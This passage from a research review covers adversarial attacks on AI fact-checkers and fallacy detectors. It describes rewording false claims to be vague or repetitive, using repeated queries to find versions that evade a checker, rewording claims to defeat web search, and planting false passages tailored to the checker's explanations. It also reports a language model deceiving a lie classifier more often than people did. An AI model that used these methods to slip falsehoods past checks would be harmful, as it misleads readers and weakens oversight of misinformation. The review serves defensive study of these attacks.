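Two further tests suggest that these weaknesses aren't limited to one set-up. When Llama-3-8B wrote the blind attacks on FEVEROUS, RoBERTa's accuracy with gold evidence fell to 72.7%, compared with 72.6% when Qwen wrote them. Leite and colleagues also suspected that training on FEVER and FEVEROUS might have made the checkers fragile, so they tested Llama-3-8B without that training, giving it only an instruction to judge the claim. With gold evidence on FEVER, its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 77.1% under the blind attack and 15.3% under the oracle attack, close to the trained version's results.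 On FEVEROUS, it fell from 78.2% to 69.1% under the blind attack and 14.6% under the oracle attack, where the trained version scored 35.4%. Training on the datasets doesn't seem to be the cause, and on FEVEROUS it may have helped.

### Why vagueness harms both search and verdict

One FEVEROUS claim was that the Malaysian plover incubates its eggs for 50 days. According to the gold evidence, the period is about 30 days. The vague version was that "the species" incubates its eggs in coastal areas for approximately one and a half months, which still contradicts the evidence. RoBERTa rejected the original claim but accepted the vague version.

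An attacker who removes specific terms from a claim weakens both the search for evidence and the verdict. A search engine needs specific words to find the right page, and the vague version no longer contains the bird's name. At the verdict stage, the checker needs something precise to compare with the evidence. "50 days" plainly conflicts with "30 days", but recognising that "one and a half months" also conflicts with it requires a conversion and some judgement about what "approximately" allows.

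The retrieval results fit this explanation. Leite and colleagues tested the search methods BM25, which matches words, and Contriever, which compares learned representations of meaning. Vague wording reduced the share of gold evidence among BM25's first five results by 53 percentage points on FEVER and 56 on FEVEROUS. Contriever's losses were 42 and 45 points. The average losses across all 15 techniques were much smaller, at 17 and 16 points for BM25 and 8 and 12 for Contriever.

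Repetition, by contrast, lowered Contriever's score by only about 2 points, although it was the second most effective technique at the verdict stage when averaged over the two datasets. It only repeated words already in the claim, so it removed nothing the search engine needed to find the evidence.

Leite and colleagues tested evidence search and claim judgment separately, never running a checker that had to do both for a vague claim. Their results suggest a rough range for such a checker on FEVER. Vague wording evaded RoBERTa for 38% of false claims when the model had the right evidence and for 73% when it had none. A checker that sometimes finds the evidence might fall somewhere between, though misleading search results could push the rate outside that range.

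Leite and colleagues cite earlier work in which vague or incomplete claims also caused substantial disagreement among human annotators, so a checker that doesn't reach a firm verdict on such a claim isn't necessarily malfunctioning.

### What fifteen tries are worth

The oracle attacker's evasion rate on FEVER is more than ten times the blind attacker's. Leite and colleagues don't calculate how much of this advantage comes simply from having 15 tries, but their rates for each technique allow a rough estimate.

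If the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of the 15 gets through on FEVER is:

1 − (1 − 0.38) × (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.07) × … ≈ 1 − 0.26 = 74%

The dots stand for the other twelve techniques. The same calculation for FEVEROUS gives 57%. The oracle attacker's observed rates were 75.9% and 43.4%.

On FEVER the two figures nearly agree, and rounding in the published rates could account for the difference. This suggests that the techniques tend to succeed on different claims, so each new version has a nearly independent chance of success. On FEVEROUS the observed rate is 13 points lower than independence predicts, probably because some claims are easy to disguise in several ways while none of the 15 techniques works on others. FEVEROUS claims are longer and come with more evidence, so the checker may still have another detail to catch when a rewording makes one vague.

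This explanation is tentative because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. The rates for the 15 techniques average 8.0% on FEVER and 5.3% on FEVEROUS, but the reported blind rates are 7.0% and 3.9%. Scaling every technique's rate down to match the blind figures would lower the predictions to about 69% and 46%. The gap on FEVEROUS would then nearly disappear, and on FEVER the oracle attacker would do somewhat better than it would if the techniques succeeded independently. With or without this adjustment, repeated tries account for most of the difference between the blind and oracle attackers.

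An operator can therefore make evasion much harder by limiting how often anyone can query the checker, unless attackers have a close copy of it to practise on. Even the oracle attacker, which succeeds on 75.9% of individual claims, would get all ten false claims in a text past the checker only about 6% of the time if the outcomes were independent. A persuader would do better to rely on one or two false claims that are easy to disguise.

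### Whether the reworded claims are still the same claims

All of these rates assume that a reworded falsehood is still a falsehood. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* argued in 2019 for checking attacks by hand. Kim and colleagues filtered out most of their model's conversational versions because they copied text, lost names or changed the meaning. When people compared a sample with the evidence, the original label still fitted only half of the discarded versions, compared with 82% of those that had passed the filters and 96% of the original FEVER claims.

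*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this problem inflates attack success rates. Two language models, GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B, rewrote each of 400 refuted FEVER claims in five ways that earlier research had suggested, including adding details, mixing in other facts and leaving out constraints. The attackers were blind and the checkers had fixed evidence.

In one example, the false claim is that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010. Mistral's version gave the correct year, 2007, and added that some insiders said filming took place in 2005. The checker stopped refuting the claim. A conventional count would record this as a success, even though Mistral had removed the error it was supposed to disguise. GPT-4.1 kept the year 2010, and the checker didn't refute its version either.

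To separate such cases automatically, Cen and colleagues split each original claim into its subject, relation, object and any qualifiers that affect its truth, such as dates and quantities. A rewording counts as valid only if a reader could still infer every part of the original from it. Their corrected measure is:

valid success rate = (rewordings that fool the checker and are valid) ÷ (all claims the checker first judged correctly)

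The correction was largest for Mistral's attempts to evade a checker based on Gemma-7B by leaving out constraints. Their success rate fell from 78.40% (294 apparent successes out of 375 claims) to 0.27% (one valid success). The rate for GPT-4.1's attempts of the same kind fell from 41.07% to 2.13%. Common safeguards would have missed these invalid successes. When Cen and colleagues kept only the GPT-4.1 versions whose overall meaning scored as similar to the original, the rate fell only from 41.07% to 40.27%.

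No attack had a valid success rate above 8.8% against the Gemma checker. This is close to the blind evasion rates of 7.0% and 3.9% that Leite and colleagues found with different attacks. The older BERT checker was sometimes much weaker. GPT-4.1's complex rewrites, which add further propositions or reasoning about time, were made blind and still got false claims past BERT with a valid success rate of 51.66%, compared with 7.47% against Gemma.

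The validity test matched the judgments of human annotators on 87.5% of 400 pairs of claims. In most of its errors, it accepted versions that the annotators had rejected, so the corrected rates are more likely to be too high than too low.

Cen and colleagues also tried to repair failed attacks. They took 40 rewordings that had fooled a checker but changed the claim, and had GPT-4.1 edit each one until it made the original false claim again. All 40 then passed the validity test, but only 9 still fooled the checker (7 fooled BERT and 2 fooled Gemma). In most of these cases, the change in meaning had fooled the checker.

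### How far this objection reaches persuasive rewording

Cen and colleagues didn't test Leite and colleagues' persuasion techniques, so Cen's corrections don't apply directly to them. Leite and colleagues did check whether the original labels still held in a sample of rewordings from the 15 techniques they kept. The annotator's verdict matched the original label for 90.2% of these rewordings, while 8.2% had become impossible to verify and 1.6% had switched between true and false.

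That is a good result by the standards of this field, but the faulty share of about 10% is larger than the average blind evasion rates, so faulty rewordings could in principle account for all of those evasions. The results for the strongest techniques on FEVER are more reliable. Only 2 of the 30 vague versions and 1 of the 30 repetitions in the sample were faulty, probably too few to explain evasion rates of 38% and 25%.

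The oracle results are more vulnerable to faulty versions. The annotator judged a random sample, whereas the oracle attacker picks the version that the checker gets most wrong, and a version that has become true is an ideal choice. If each version had an independent 10% chance of being faulty, about 79% of claims would have at least one faulty version among their 15. Most of those faulty versions would be unverifiable rather than true, so they wouldn't all lead to a verdict of "true". Still, some of the 75.9% may be attacks that a fair judge would reject, and the random sample can't show how many.

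FEVER's labels are another source of error. Leite and colleagues print ten examples of successful evasions, one of which rewords the claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record. FEVER labels this claim false, but the gold evidence describes the album as her fourth studio album and third major-label record. The claim is true, and the checker was right to accept the reworded version.

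The two groups also disagree about what counts as the same claim. Leite and colleagues require only that the new version is still false, while Cen and colleagues require that the original falsehood can be recovered from it. The plover claim probably meets the first standard and fails the second, because nobody could recover "50 days", or even the name of the bird, from the vague version. Which standard is better depends on what the persuader wants. A version that leaves out the number is no use to someone who needs readers to believe that number, but "approximately one and a half months" may be enough for someone who wants to leave a general false impression.

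### People and a language model as attackers

A persuasive AI is more worrying if it can disguise falsehoods better than people can. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI attacks on a classifier that judges whether the writer of a personal story is telling the truth. The classifier judges from the wording alone, without evidence, so it resembles a checker in a claim-only test. It was 78% accurate before any attack.

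The researchers asked both people and Llama 3.3, a language model from 2024, to rewrite a story so that the classifier would reverse its verdict, without changing the story's meaning. Each attacker had up to ten attempts and saw the new verdict and the classifier's confidence after each one. The classifier had originally judged all the stories correctly with at least 80% confidence. After exclusions, the comparison covered 223 human attackers and 278 attacks by the model.

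The language model made lies pass as truth in 90.6% of cases, and people did so in 52.7%. The model reached its best result after an average of 2.4 attempts, compared with 4.2 for people. But people were better at making true stories look deceptive, succeeding in 52.2% of cases while the model succeeded in 4.2%.

Whether the goal was to make a story look true or false, the model added the kind of sensory and contextual detail that the classifier associates with truth, and it removed words about thinking. People added or removed these features depending on the goal.

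Rewording alone accounted for part of the model's success. When the researchers asked it for a plain paraphrase without mentioning deception, 35.4% of the lies passed as truth, compared with 53.8% on the first attempt when they told it to deceive. So someone who uses a language model just to tidy up the prose of a false account may get it past such a classifier by accident.

The model's advantage here doesn't come from changing the stories' meaning. A separate group of 349 people rated whether each rewritten story followed from a short summary of the original. They rated the model's versions as highly as the originals but the human versions lower, and the researchers excluded the 70 lowest-rated human versions. A long story presumably gives a writer more room than an eight-word FEVER claim to change the wording without changing the facts.

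Llama 3.3 almost never made truths look false in Pfründer and colleagues' test, while sabotage rates were high in Leite and colleagues' tests. The likely reason is that Leite and colleagues' checkers compared claims with evidence. Such a checker may call a claim false as soon as the wording drifts, and almost any rewriting causes some drift. To fool a classifier that looks only at style, the attacker has to add signs of lying, which Llama 3.3 didn't do successfully. Pfründer and colleagues tested only one classifier, and a different one might have other weaknesses.

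### Small checkers and short claims

The checkers in these experiments are small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and old by the standards of late 2026. Leite and colleagues chose small open models because others can rerun the tests and because commercial models change without notice. A current leading model would probably detect that a month and a half isn't 30 days. The contrast between BERT and Gemma in Cen and colleagues' results suggests that a better checker can remove most of an attack's effect. But in Leite and colleagues' tests, the two language models were no more robust overall than the much smaller RoBERTa.

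The persuasive rewordings also came from small models. Leite and colleagues expect that a more capable model could make some of the weaker techniques effective. These experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well false claims reworded by one leading model would evade another used as the fact-checker.

FEVER and FEVEROUS claims are in English, and nearly all concern matters that a Wikipedia page can settle, such as the year of a film or the location of a football club. Political and medical claims often have no gold evidence that settles them. Because gold evidence reduced blind evasion from about 31% to 7% or less, evasion rates on political and medical claims may be closer to the claim-only figures.

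### Defences

Researchers have tested few defences. Liu and colleagues surveyed 38 kinds of attack on claims and found published defences against only 10. When they included attacks on evidence, they found defences against 13 of 53 kinds.

In the FEVER 2.0 contest, only one team submitted a repaired system, which improved the search across several articles and added rules for date arithmetic. Its score rose from 32.9% to 36.6% on the attackers' claims and slightly on ordinary claims. CLEVER, a later method described by Liu and colleagues, is designed to reduce models' reliance on how claims are phrased. It trains one model on claims alone and another on claims with evidence, then subtracts the first model's output from the second's. This raised BERT's accuracy on some kinds of reworded claims by around 10 points.

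Training on attacks can help the search stage. *Robust Information Retrieval for False Claims with Distracting Entities* (2021) found that false claims mention irrelevant people and things more often than true ones do, which makes the search less accurate. Training the retriever on synthetic false claims of this kind improved its recall. Leite and colleagues did not test any defence against persuasive rewording, and they warn that training on persuasive examples may not restore a checker's accuracy.

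A checker can also try to undo the rewording before it searches for evidence. *BiCon-Gate* (Park and Zubiaga, 2026) does this for claims in conversations. It restores missing punctuation and capital letters, replaces pronouns with the names they refer to, and keeps the new version only if a second model classifies it as still fitting the conversation. The share of the right evidence that the search ranked first rose from 53.5% to 55.6%. The gain came from replacing pronouns, as restoring punctuation and capitals did not improve retrieval. The second model was added because, in earlier work, replacing pronouns without a check on meaning had improved the search but slightly lowered the accuracy of the verdicts.

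This approach is unlikely to help much with deliberate vagueness. A pronoun usually refers to something earlier in the conversation, so software can look it up. But if a persuader writes "the species" and "approximately one and a half months" in a post that never names the bird, software can't recover the missing details from the post.

Leite and colleagues suggest richer evidence as a remedy. They note that vague wording got 38% of false claims past RoBERTa on FEVER but only 15% on FEVEROUS, which has more than twice as many pieces of evidence per claim. But FEVEROUS claims are also three times as long, and a long claim may keep some checkable detail after a rewrite. A fair test would vary the amount of evidence for the same claims. It would also need to measure sabotage, because blind sabotage was slightly more common on FEVEROUS despite the additional evidence.

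## Tests of fact-checkers that search the web

A checker with a search engine can look up facts that its language model never learned. But it has to find its own evidence, so its verdict depends on the claim's wording and on what people have put on the web, and an attacker can try to exploit either.

### How a search-enabled checker works

*Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to explain why fact-checkers that break a claim into questions are harder to fool than simpler ones. The claim is that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A simple system searches for the claim as it is worded. A more recent one first turns it into several questions, such as what kind of source first published the letter. A language model then writes search queries, reads the top results and decides whether to search again. In this example, the search leads to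 Scoopertino, a satirical website that makes up news about Apple, and the checker rejects the claim.

These systems plan their searches differently. InFact writes its questions at the start, while DEFAME chooses each search based on earlier results. *OpenFC* (2026) instead trained one compact model to decide how to phrase queries, which sources to open and when to stop.

Misspellings affect these systems less than older ones. Older systems often pass the claim's wording directly to a search engine and then to a small classifier, so a misspelt name may match nothing. A language model usually recognises the name and spells it correctly in its own query. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates of 4.3% to 12.1% for four kinds of distorted spelling, tested on DEFAME and two other search-enabled systems, HiSS and LEMMA. Swapping in a common synonym is probably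 also a weak attack, since a language model interprets both words the same way. Rare synonyms may do more harm by weakening a keyword search. Ou and colleagues include them in their own attack but didn't test synonyms separately.

They left out one result because HiSS refused to judge so many of the distorted claims. A refusal might satisfy someone trying to evade the fact-checker, but claims that garbled would also put off human readers. Older models sometimes refused ordinary claims too. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, declined to classify 43% of the claims in a collection covering 30 languages.

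### Accuracy when nobody attacks

In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on political and financial claims from 2025. They took the claims from Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers write for posts on X. Their measure, macro-F1, gives equal weight to performance on true and false claims, so a checker can't score well just by giving the more common answer.

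Search raised scores considerably. Grok-4.3, the strongest model tested, scored 53.9 when it answered directly, 71.6 when it reasoned first and 83.8 when it could search. With search, Gemini-2.5-Flash rose from 68.0 to 78.1, and the small GPT-5-nano from 38.1 to 75.6. The table shows the scores with search for Grok-4.3 and GPT-5-nano.

| Language | Grok-4.3, politics | Grok-4.3, finance | GPT-5-nano, politics | GPT-5-nano, finance |
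|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.1 | 83.1 | 81.2 | 74.0 |
| Spanish | 80.2 | 81.8 | 74.8 | 70.0 |
| French | 82.5 | 77.0 | 73.3 | 59.5 |
| Japanese | 88.5 | 92.5 | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Portuguese | 83.0 | 81.7 | 76.2 | 69.4 |

Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, which agreed with an independent judgment in 90.3% of audited cases. The claims also differ between languages, and there are only 106 French and 127 Japanese financial claims. The high Japanese scores therefore aren't evidence that Grok-4.3 checks Japanese claims better than English ones.

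*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) compared languages more fairly by testing eight models on the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. The models did better in English by an average of 0.046 in AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random true claim above a random false one. For the two smallest models, the gap was 0.116 and 0.130. False claims in languages other than English are therefore probably more likely to evade a checker that runs on a small model than one that runs on a larger model.

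Scores are much lower on claims that a model can't settle from memory. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested DEFAME with six models on claims published in the last quarter of 2025, then picked out 154 claims for which none of the six had enough of the relevant facts in memory. With three possible verdicts, including *not enough evidence*, GPT-5.2 was right on 52.0% of these claims, Gemini 3 Pro on 59.1% and Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate, on 63.6%.

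Since 105 of the 154 claims are false, a program that always answered "refuted" would have been right 68.2% of the time, more often than any of the six models. But the best model on macro-F1, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 55.9, while that program would score about 27. Still, a checker at this level is far from reliable enough for a platform to run unsupervised.

Older claims are easier to check partly because somebody has already checked them. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on about 6,000 PolitiFact claims. The search version of GPT-4o linked to the PolitiFact article that had settled the claim in 46% of its answers. A high score on such claims therefore partly measures how well the model finds a published verdict. Models are weaker at checking new falsehoods, at least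 until a human fact-checker writes about them.

### Rewording a claim to defeat the search

Ou and colleagues' attack, DECEIVE-AFC, changes only the claim. The attacker can't see inside the target system or alter its sources. It revises each claim for up to ten rounds using the verdicts and explanations of a different search-enabled checker, then submits the finished claim to the target. The attack is therefore oracle against the practice checker and blind against the target. This is probably closer to what a real persuader could do than a purely oracle or purely blind attack.

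The attacks fall into three classes:

- Some make the search worse, through unusual words, indirect names or extra background that leads the checker to irrelevant pages.
- Others make the claim harder to interpret once the evidence is in, for example through tangled syntax or true but irrelevant additions.
- The rest turn a simple claim into a chain of questions. If the false claim about who directed *Bullitt* described the film without naming it, the checker would first have to work out which film it was.

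Irrelevant search results can lower a fact-checker's accuracy even when the right evidence is among them. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested this by placing the gold evidence for FEVEROUS claims within unrelated text. Qwen2.5-7B was 82% accurate with the evidence alone, 62% with no evidence, and 52% with the evidence in the middle of a long unrelated passage. The larger and newer Qwen3-32B stayed between 76% and 83% with the evidence in the same position.

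Ou and colleagues tested DECEIVE-AFC on 1,642 real claims, about half of them true. The table gives percentages.

| Checker | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate | Best spelling attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice checker | 90.5 | 57.4 | 36.6 | not tested |
| DEFAME | 78.7 | 53.7 | 31.4 | 8.9 |
| HiSS | 77.5 | 61.9 | 19.5 | 8.5 |
| LEMMA | 66.1 | 51.1 | 18.8 | 12.1 |

After the attacks, DEFAME and LEMMA did little better than guessing. The attacks kept most of their effectiveness when used on DEFAME instead of the practice checker, and about half of it when used on HiSS and LEMMA. But they failed on more than two-thirds of the claims that DEFAME had originally judged correctly.

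These figures combine evasion and sabotage, which Ou and colleagues don't report separately. Their precision and recall figures for the practice checker imply that accuracy fell from about 85% to 40% on one of the two classes of claim, and from about 96% to 75% on the other. They don't make clear which class is the false claims, so the evasion rate could be roughly 53% or roughly 22%.

The practice checker was 90.5% accurate before the attack, but Ou and colleagues explain that it can often find an article containing both the claim and its verdict. An attack on such a claim may succeed mainly by hiding that article from the search. No such article exists for a new falsehood, so the attack might have less effect, though the checker would start from a lower accuracy.

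### Which models faced the attack

GPT-4o wrote the reworded claims, and its search version was the practice checker. Ou and colleagues don't state which language models the three target systems used. If any of them also used GPT-4o, the attack's success against those systems would be weaker evidence that it carries over to unfamiliar models.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun with the leading models of late 2026. The DEFAME results in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* use newer models, but they involve no attack, different claims and a third possible verdict, so they can't show whether those models resist rewording better. A stronger model would probably cope with tangled syntax and indirect names, and Qwen3-32B's stable performance amid irrelevant text suggests the same. But a stronger attacker would also write better rewordings.

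### Whether the reworded claims stayed the same

DECEIVE-AFC automatically checks each revision of a claim. The revision must score at least 0.85 for similarity in meaning to the original, and a second model must judge that each version implies the other. The targeted fact-checker's explanation must also stay on topic, so that a person reading it wouldn't immediately notice something wrong.

For the final count, Ou and colleagues relaxed these rules by lowering the similarity threshold to 0.70 and requiring only that the new version not contradict the original. People reviewed the claims that passed only the looser test, but the researchers don't report how often those reviewers agreed. Many of the attacks must have depended on this review, because a claim with added background includes information that the original doesn't imply, so it can't pass a strict test of mutual implication.

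The looser rules allow a problem that Cen and colleagues found with fixed evidence. A rewording can fool the checker by dropping the false part of the claim, and a similarity filter seldom catches this change. Conditional or speculative phrasing in DECEIVE-AFC carries a similar risk, because saying that something may be so can be true even when saying that it is so would be false.

Ou and colleagues found that when revision included no check on meaning, verdicts flipped for 43.3% of claims, but only 23.1% of claims counted as valid successes. Nearly half of the flips therefore came from claims that had changed too much. With the check, verdicts flipped for 42.1% of claims, and 36.6% of claims were valid successes.

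### Planting evidence for the checker to find

An attacker can also cause a wrong verdict by changing the evidence. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2023) tested two forms of this attack on older checkers that used Wikipedia. The attacker can hide evidence by editing the passage that settles a claim so that it no longer settles it, which tends to leave the checker undecided, or can plant false passages that support the claim. Hiding evidence worked only if the attacker could replace the original text, whereas planted passages could change the verdict even while the correct passage was still there. Planting is therefore much easier on the open web, where almost anyone can publish a page but few people can edit a newspaper's archive.

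He et al. extended the planting of false passages to DEFAME and InFact, which split a claim into questions. Both ran on GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model. Splitting the claim gives some protection, because a false passage about the claim as a whole may not answer any of the questions. In the Fact2Fiction attack, the attacker gets around this by first submitting the claim to the checker and reading its explanation, then writing false passages about the points that the verdict was based on.

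Each claim came with an average of 823 genuine pieces of evidence. Adding about eight false ones (1%) reversed the verdict on 42.4% of the claims that DEFAME had judged correctly and 46.0% of those that InFact had. Adding 8% raised these figures to 63.6% and 59.9%. Across the tests, the success rates were 8.9 to 21.2 percentage points higher than those of PoisonedRAG, the best earlier attack. As with DECEIVE-AFC, the rates include both evasion and sabotage.

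The attackers used the checker's explanations to decide which questions to target with the most false passages. When they stopped doing this, their success rate against InFact at the 1% level fell from 46.0% to 33.6%. Readers might reasonably want detailed reasons for each verdict, but publishing them also shows an attacker what to contradict.

A persuader who only writes an argument cannot plant evidence this way, because they control the claim but none of the pages that the checker will consult. Someone who can also run websites or edit public ones controls some of those pages too. If the argument itself is published on the public web, a checker may later retrieve it as evidence for the claims it makes. In the crudest attack that He and colleagues tried, the planted text merely repeated the false claim or denied the true one. At the 1% level, this reversed 17.8% of DEFAME's verdicts and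 14.6% of InFact's, though some of those reversals may be ordinary variation between runs.

The laboratory success rates probably overstate what planting passages would achieve on the live web. He and colleagues put their passages straight into a fixed collection, whereas a real attacker would need a search engine to index the pages and rank them highly. In *Debate to Deceive*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) likewise inserted text directly into the evidence, and got past most of the defences they tested. Such experiments do show how readily a model follows the evidence it receives. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) made misleading edits to gold evidence, and the English accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 80.0% to 16.8%.

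### Defences and their costs

A fact-checker can restate a convoluted claim plainly before searching. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) applies this idea to checking citations, and cites earlier methods that turn a messy post into a clear claim or a question into a better search query. Restating should help against padding and tangled syntax, but nobody appears to have tested it against DECEIVE-AFC. It requires at least one more call to a language model for each claim and, like splitting a text into atomic facts, can drop a qualification that the truth of the claim depends on.

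Fact2Fiction attacks fact-checkers by planting evidence prepared for a particular wording of a claim. When the systems checked a paraphrase instead, the attack's success rate with planted evidence at the 1% level fell only from 42.4% to 39.4% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 39.4% on InFact.

Filtering the evidence did more, cutting the success rates to 26.0% and 26.6%. Planted passages tend to resemble one another, so a filter can discard groups of unusually similar results. However, the share of claims on which DEFAME gave *any* wrong verdict fell only from 55.8% to 47.2%. Many of the remaining errors were verdicts of conflicting or insufficient evidence, which may leave a false claim unflagged. Honest reports of the same event also resemble one another, so the filter may discard good evidence, and the published figures don't measure this loss.

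Directing the checker to better sources has had mixed results. Singh and colleagues gave three models the links that Community Notes writers had cited. Grok-4.3 gained 2.0 points and GPT-5-nano gained 1.5, while Gemini-2.5-Flash lost 0.7, which was not statistically significant. Grok-4.3 also cited fewer pages, about 14 per claim instead of 22, which could save money where search services charge tens of dollars per 1,000 sources.

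DeVerna and colleagues found a far larger gain when they supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. The macro-F1 scores of models without search, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from between 0.1 and 0.3 to as much as 0.90. But the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so the models had little left to work out. This defence also works only for claims that a human fact-checker has already investigated.

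For claims in less widely used languages, machine translation into English is an easy partial remedy. Shah found that it recovered much, but not all, of the accuracy lost on Greek and Romanian claims. To defend against rewording, Ou and colleagues also suggest training the checker on pairs of original and reworded claims and having it verify its own search queries before relying on the results, but they tested neither defence.

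## Tests of fallacy detectors and of models that judge arguments

Fallacy detectors and language models that judge whole arguments have less evidence to work with than fact-checkers do, because a search seldom finds a document that establishes whether an inference is reasonable.

### Why the same inference can be sound or fallacious

Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) argue in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* that textbooks are too quick to call *post hoc* reasoning a fallacy. Textbooks do so because one event can follow another without being caused by it. In the paper's example, someone eats a mushroom, feels sick a few hours later and blames the mushroom. That is sensible, because mushrooms can contain toxins that cause nausea. It is less sensible if the person gets airsick easily and is sitting in a plane that has just taken off.

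Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose that 1% of such mushrooms are poisonous, that a poisonous one makes people sick 90% of the time, and that the chance of feeling sick that evening for some other reason is 0.5%. The probability that the mushroom was poisonous is then:

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 65%

If the chance of feeling sick anyway is 30%, as it might be on the plane, the same calculation gives about 3%. The person could use the same words in both cases, so a detector that reads only those words would have to give both the same verdict.

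Boudry and his co-authors turn this into a dilemma that they call the Fallacy Fork. A strict definition of the post hoc fallacy covers only the claim that A must have caused B because B followed A. That argument is plainly invalid, but hardly anyone makes it. Even a committed homeopath doesn't think that one recovery after one pill proves the pill works. If the definition is loosened to fit what people really say, such as that A *probably* caused B, examples are everywhere. But many of them are reasonable, and telling the good ones from the bad takes background knowledge that the definition leaves out. Personal attacks raise the same problem. A speaker's think-tank membership doesn't make their case against climate science false, but it may be a fair reason to trust them less.

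In *The Fallacy Fallacy*, an essay for general readers in Persuasion, Boudry adds that students told to look for fallacies who can't find any tend to widen their definition until they can. Annotators paid to label fallacies may well do the same.

The philosopher Douglas Walton described more than sixty *argumentation schemes*, which are common patterns of everyday reasoning, and gave each a set of *critical questions* for judging whether an argument of that kind is good. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) explains that the questions for an appeal to an expert are whether the person is a genuine expert, whether the expertise is in the relevant field, and whether the person is speaking within it. An argument about the climate that cites a named climatologist passes, but the same argument citing a talk-show host is fallacious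 because it fails the first question. Another school, pragma-dialectics, defines fallacies as breaches of the rules for a reasonable discussion rather than as bad forms of inference.

Boudry and colleagues argue that pragma-dialectics faces its own version of the dilemma. They also argue that Walton's account of *post hoc* reasoning amounts to a warning against jumping to conclusions, which leaves nearly all of the problem unsolved.

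Walton's reply is more useful to someone building a detector than they allow, though, because it identifies what the software should check. But most of the answers are not in the text. Whether a named person is a real climatologist is a factual question, so a detector would need to search for evidence to answer it, and a persuader could try to defeat that search in the same ways as any other.

### How well software names a fallacy

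Most tests require less than this. The model only has to identify which fallacy on a list a short argument contains. LOGIC is the best-known collection of such arguments. *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (Jeong, Jang and Park, 2025) compared several generations of classifiers on it, and Papadopulos and colleagues later tested newer language models.

| System | Published | Accuracy on LOGIC (%) |
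|---|---|---|
| Classifier by LOGIC's creators | 2022 | 48 |
| Classifier that looks up similar cases | 2023 | 76 |
| GPT-4, given no help | 2025 | 40 |
| RoBERTa, trained with added queries | 2025 | 80 |
| GPT-4o, matching arguments to patterns | 2026 | 73.5 |
| o4-mini, with patterns and similar examples | 2026 | 74.2 |

RoBERTa, which Jeong and her co-authors trained on labelled examples from the dataset, scored highest. The language models in the table had no such training. GPT-4's successors scored considerably higher than GPT-4, and GPT-4o reached 62.7% even without the patterns, but neither of the 2026 results matched RoBERTa's. None of these models is close to the best of late 2026, so the figures probably understate what a current model could do.

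Models detect some kinds of fallacy less accurately than others. Papadopulos and her co-authors separated fallacies with a recognisable structure, such as circular reasoning, from those that depend more on meaning, such as red herrings. Accuracy on the second group was about 22% lower on average. GPT-4.1 mini missed every case of equivocation, the fallacy of using a word in two senses. A persuader who wanted to avoid detection would presumably choose the fallacies that models miss most often.

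Some of the "errors" are debatable. In one example, a doctor defends a drug for acute pancreatitis by saying that the department has used it for years and has been satisfied with the results. LOGIC labels this an appeal to irrelevant authority. o4-mini called it an appeal to popularity, which is also plausible. When the researchers let the same model give five answers for each argument, its first answer was right 66.7% of the time, and at least one of the five was right 88.5% of the time. Confusing similar types of fallacy does little harm if a system only has to flag fallacious arguments.

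A high score on another dataset can also be misleading. On fallacies from US presidential debates, o4-mini scored 81.7% when it was shown a similar labelled example of each type. But 62.5% of the test items are labelled "emotional language", so a program that always gave that answer would score 62.5%.

People disagree about these labels too. *MAFALDA* (2023), a benchmark that combines several collections of fallacies, reviews agreement among annotators in earlier studies, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was between 0.46 and 0.60 for political debates and 0.515 for Reddit comments. It reached 0.79 when annotators only had to spot personal attacks. *MAFALDA* concludes that many passages have more than one defensible label, and it counts any of them as correct.

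That seems a sensible way to score a detector, but it makes the detector harder to deploy, because a writer whose argument is flagged can often find a competent reader who would not have flagged it.

### False alarms on sound arguments

The LOGIC dataset contains no sound arguments, so researchers have to measure false alarms on other texts. *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025) tested whether nine language models could tell if a sentence contained a fallacy. The models caught almost all of the fallacies but also flagged many logically sound sentences as fallacious.

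Some benchmarks include sound texts, but Singh, Pathak and Singh found these texts too easy. Two annotators read 183 of them from four benchmarks. Only 3 were sound arguments of a type that also has a fallacious form, such as an appeal to a real expert. The rest were bare opinions, off-topic remarks, fragments, or arguments that resemble no listed fallacy. A detector can classify all of these correctly without having to tell a good appeal to authority from a bad one.

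The researchers therefore had a language model write the missing cases. For each fallacious argument, it wrote a sound one on the same topic that used the same scheme and answered the critical question. They tested ModernBERT, a small classifier they had trained on a collection of comments on news stories called CoCoLoFa. They also tested three language models without that training. The table gives the percentage of each kind of text that the detectors flagged.

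| Detector | CoCoLoFa's own sound texts | Sound arguments with the form of a fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 16.6 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1 | 37.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5 | 33.0 |

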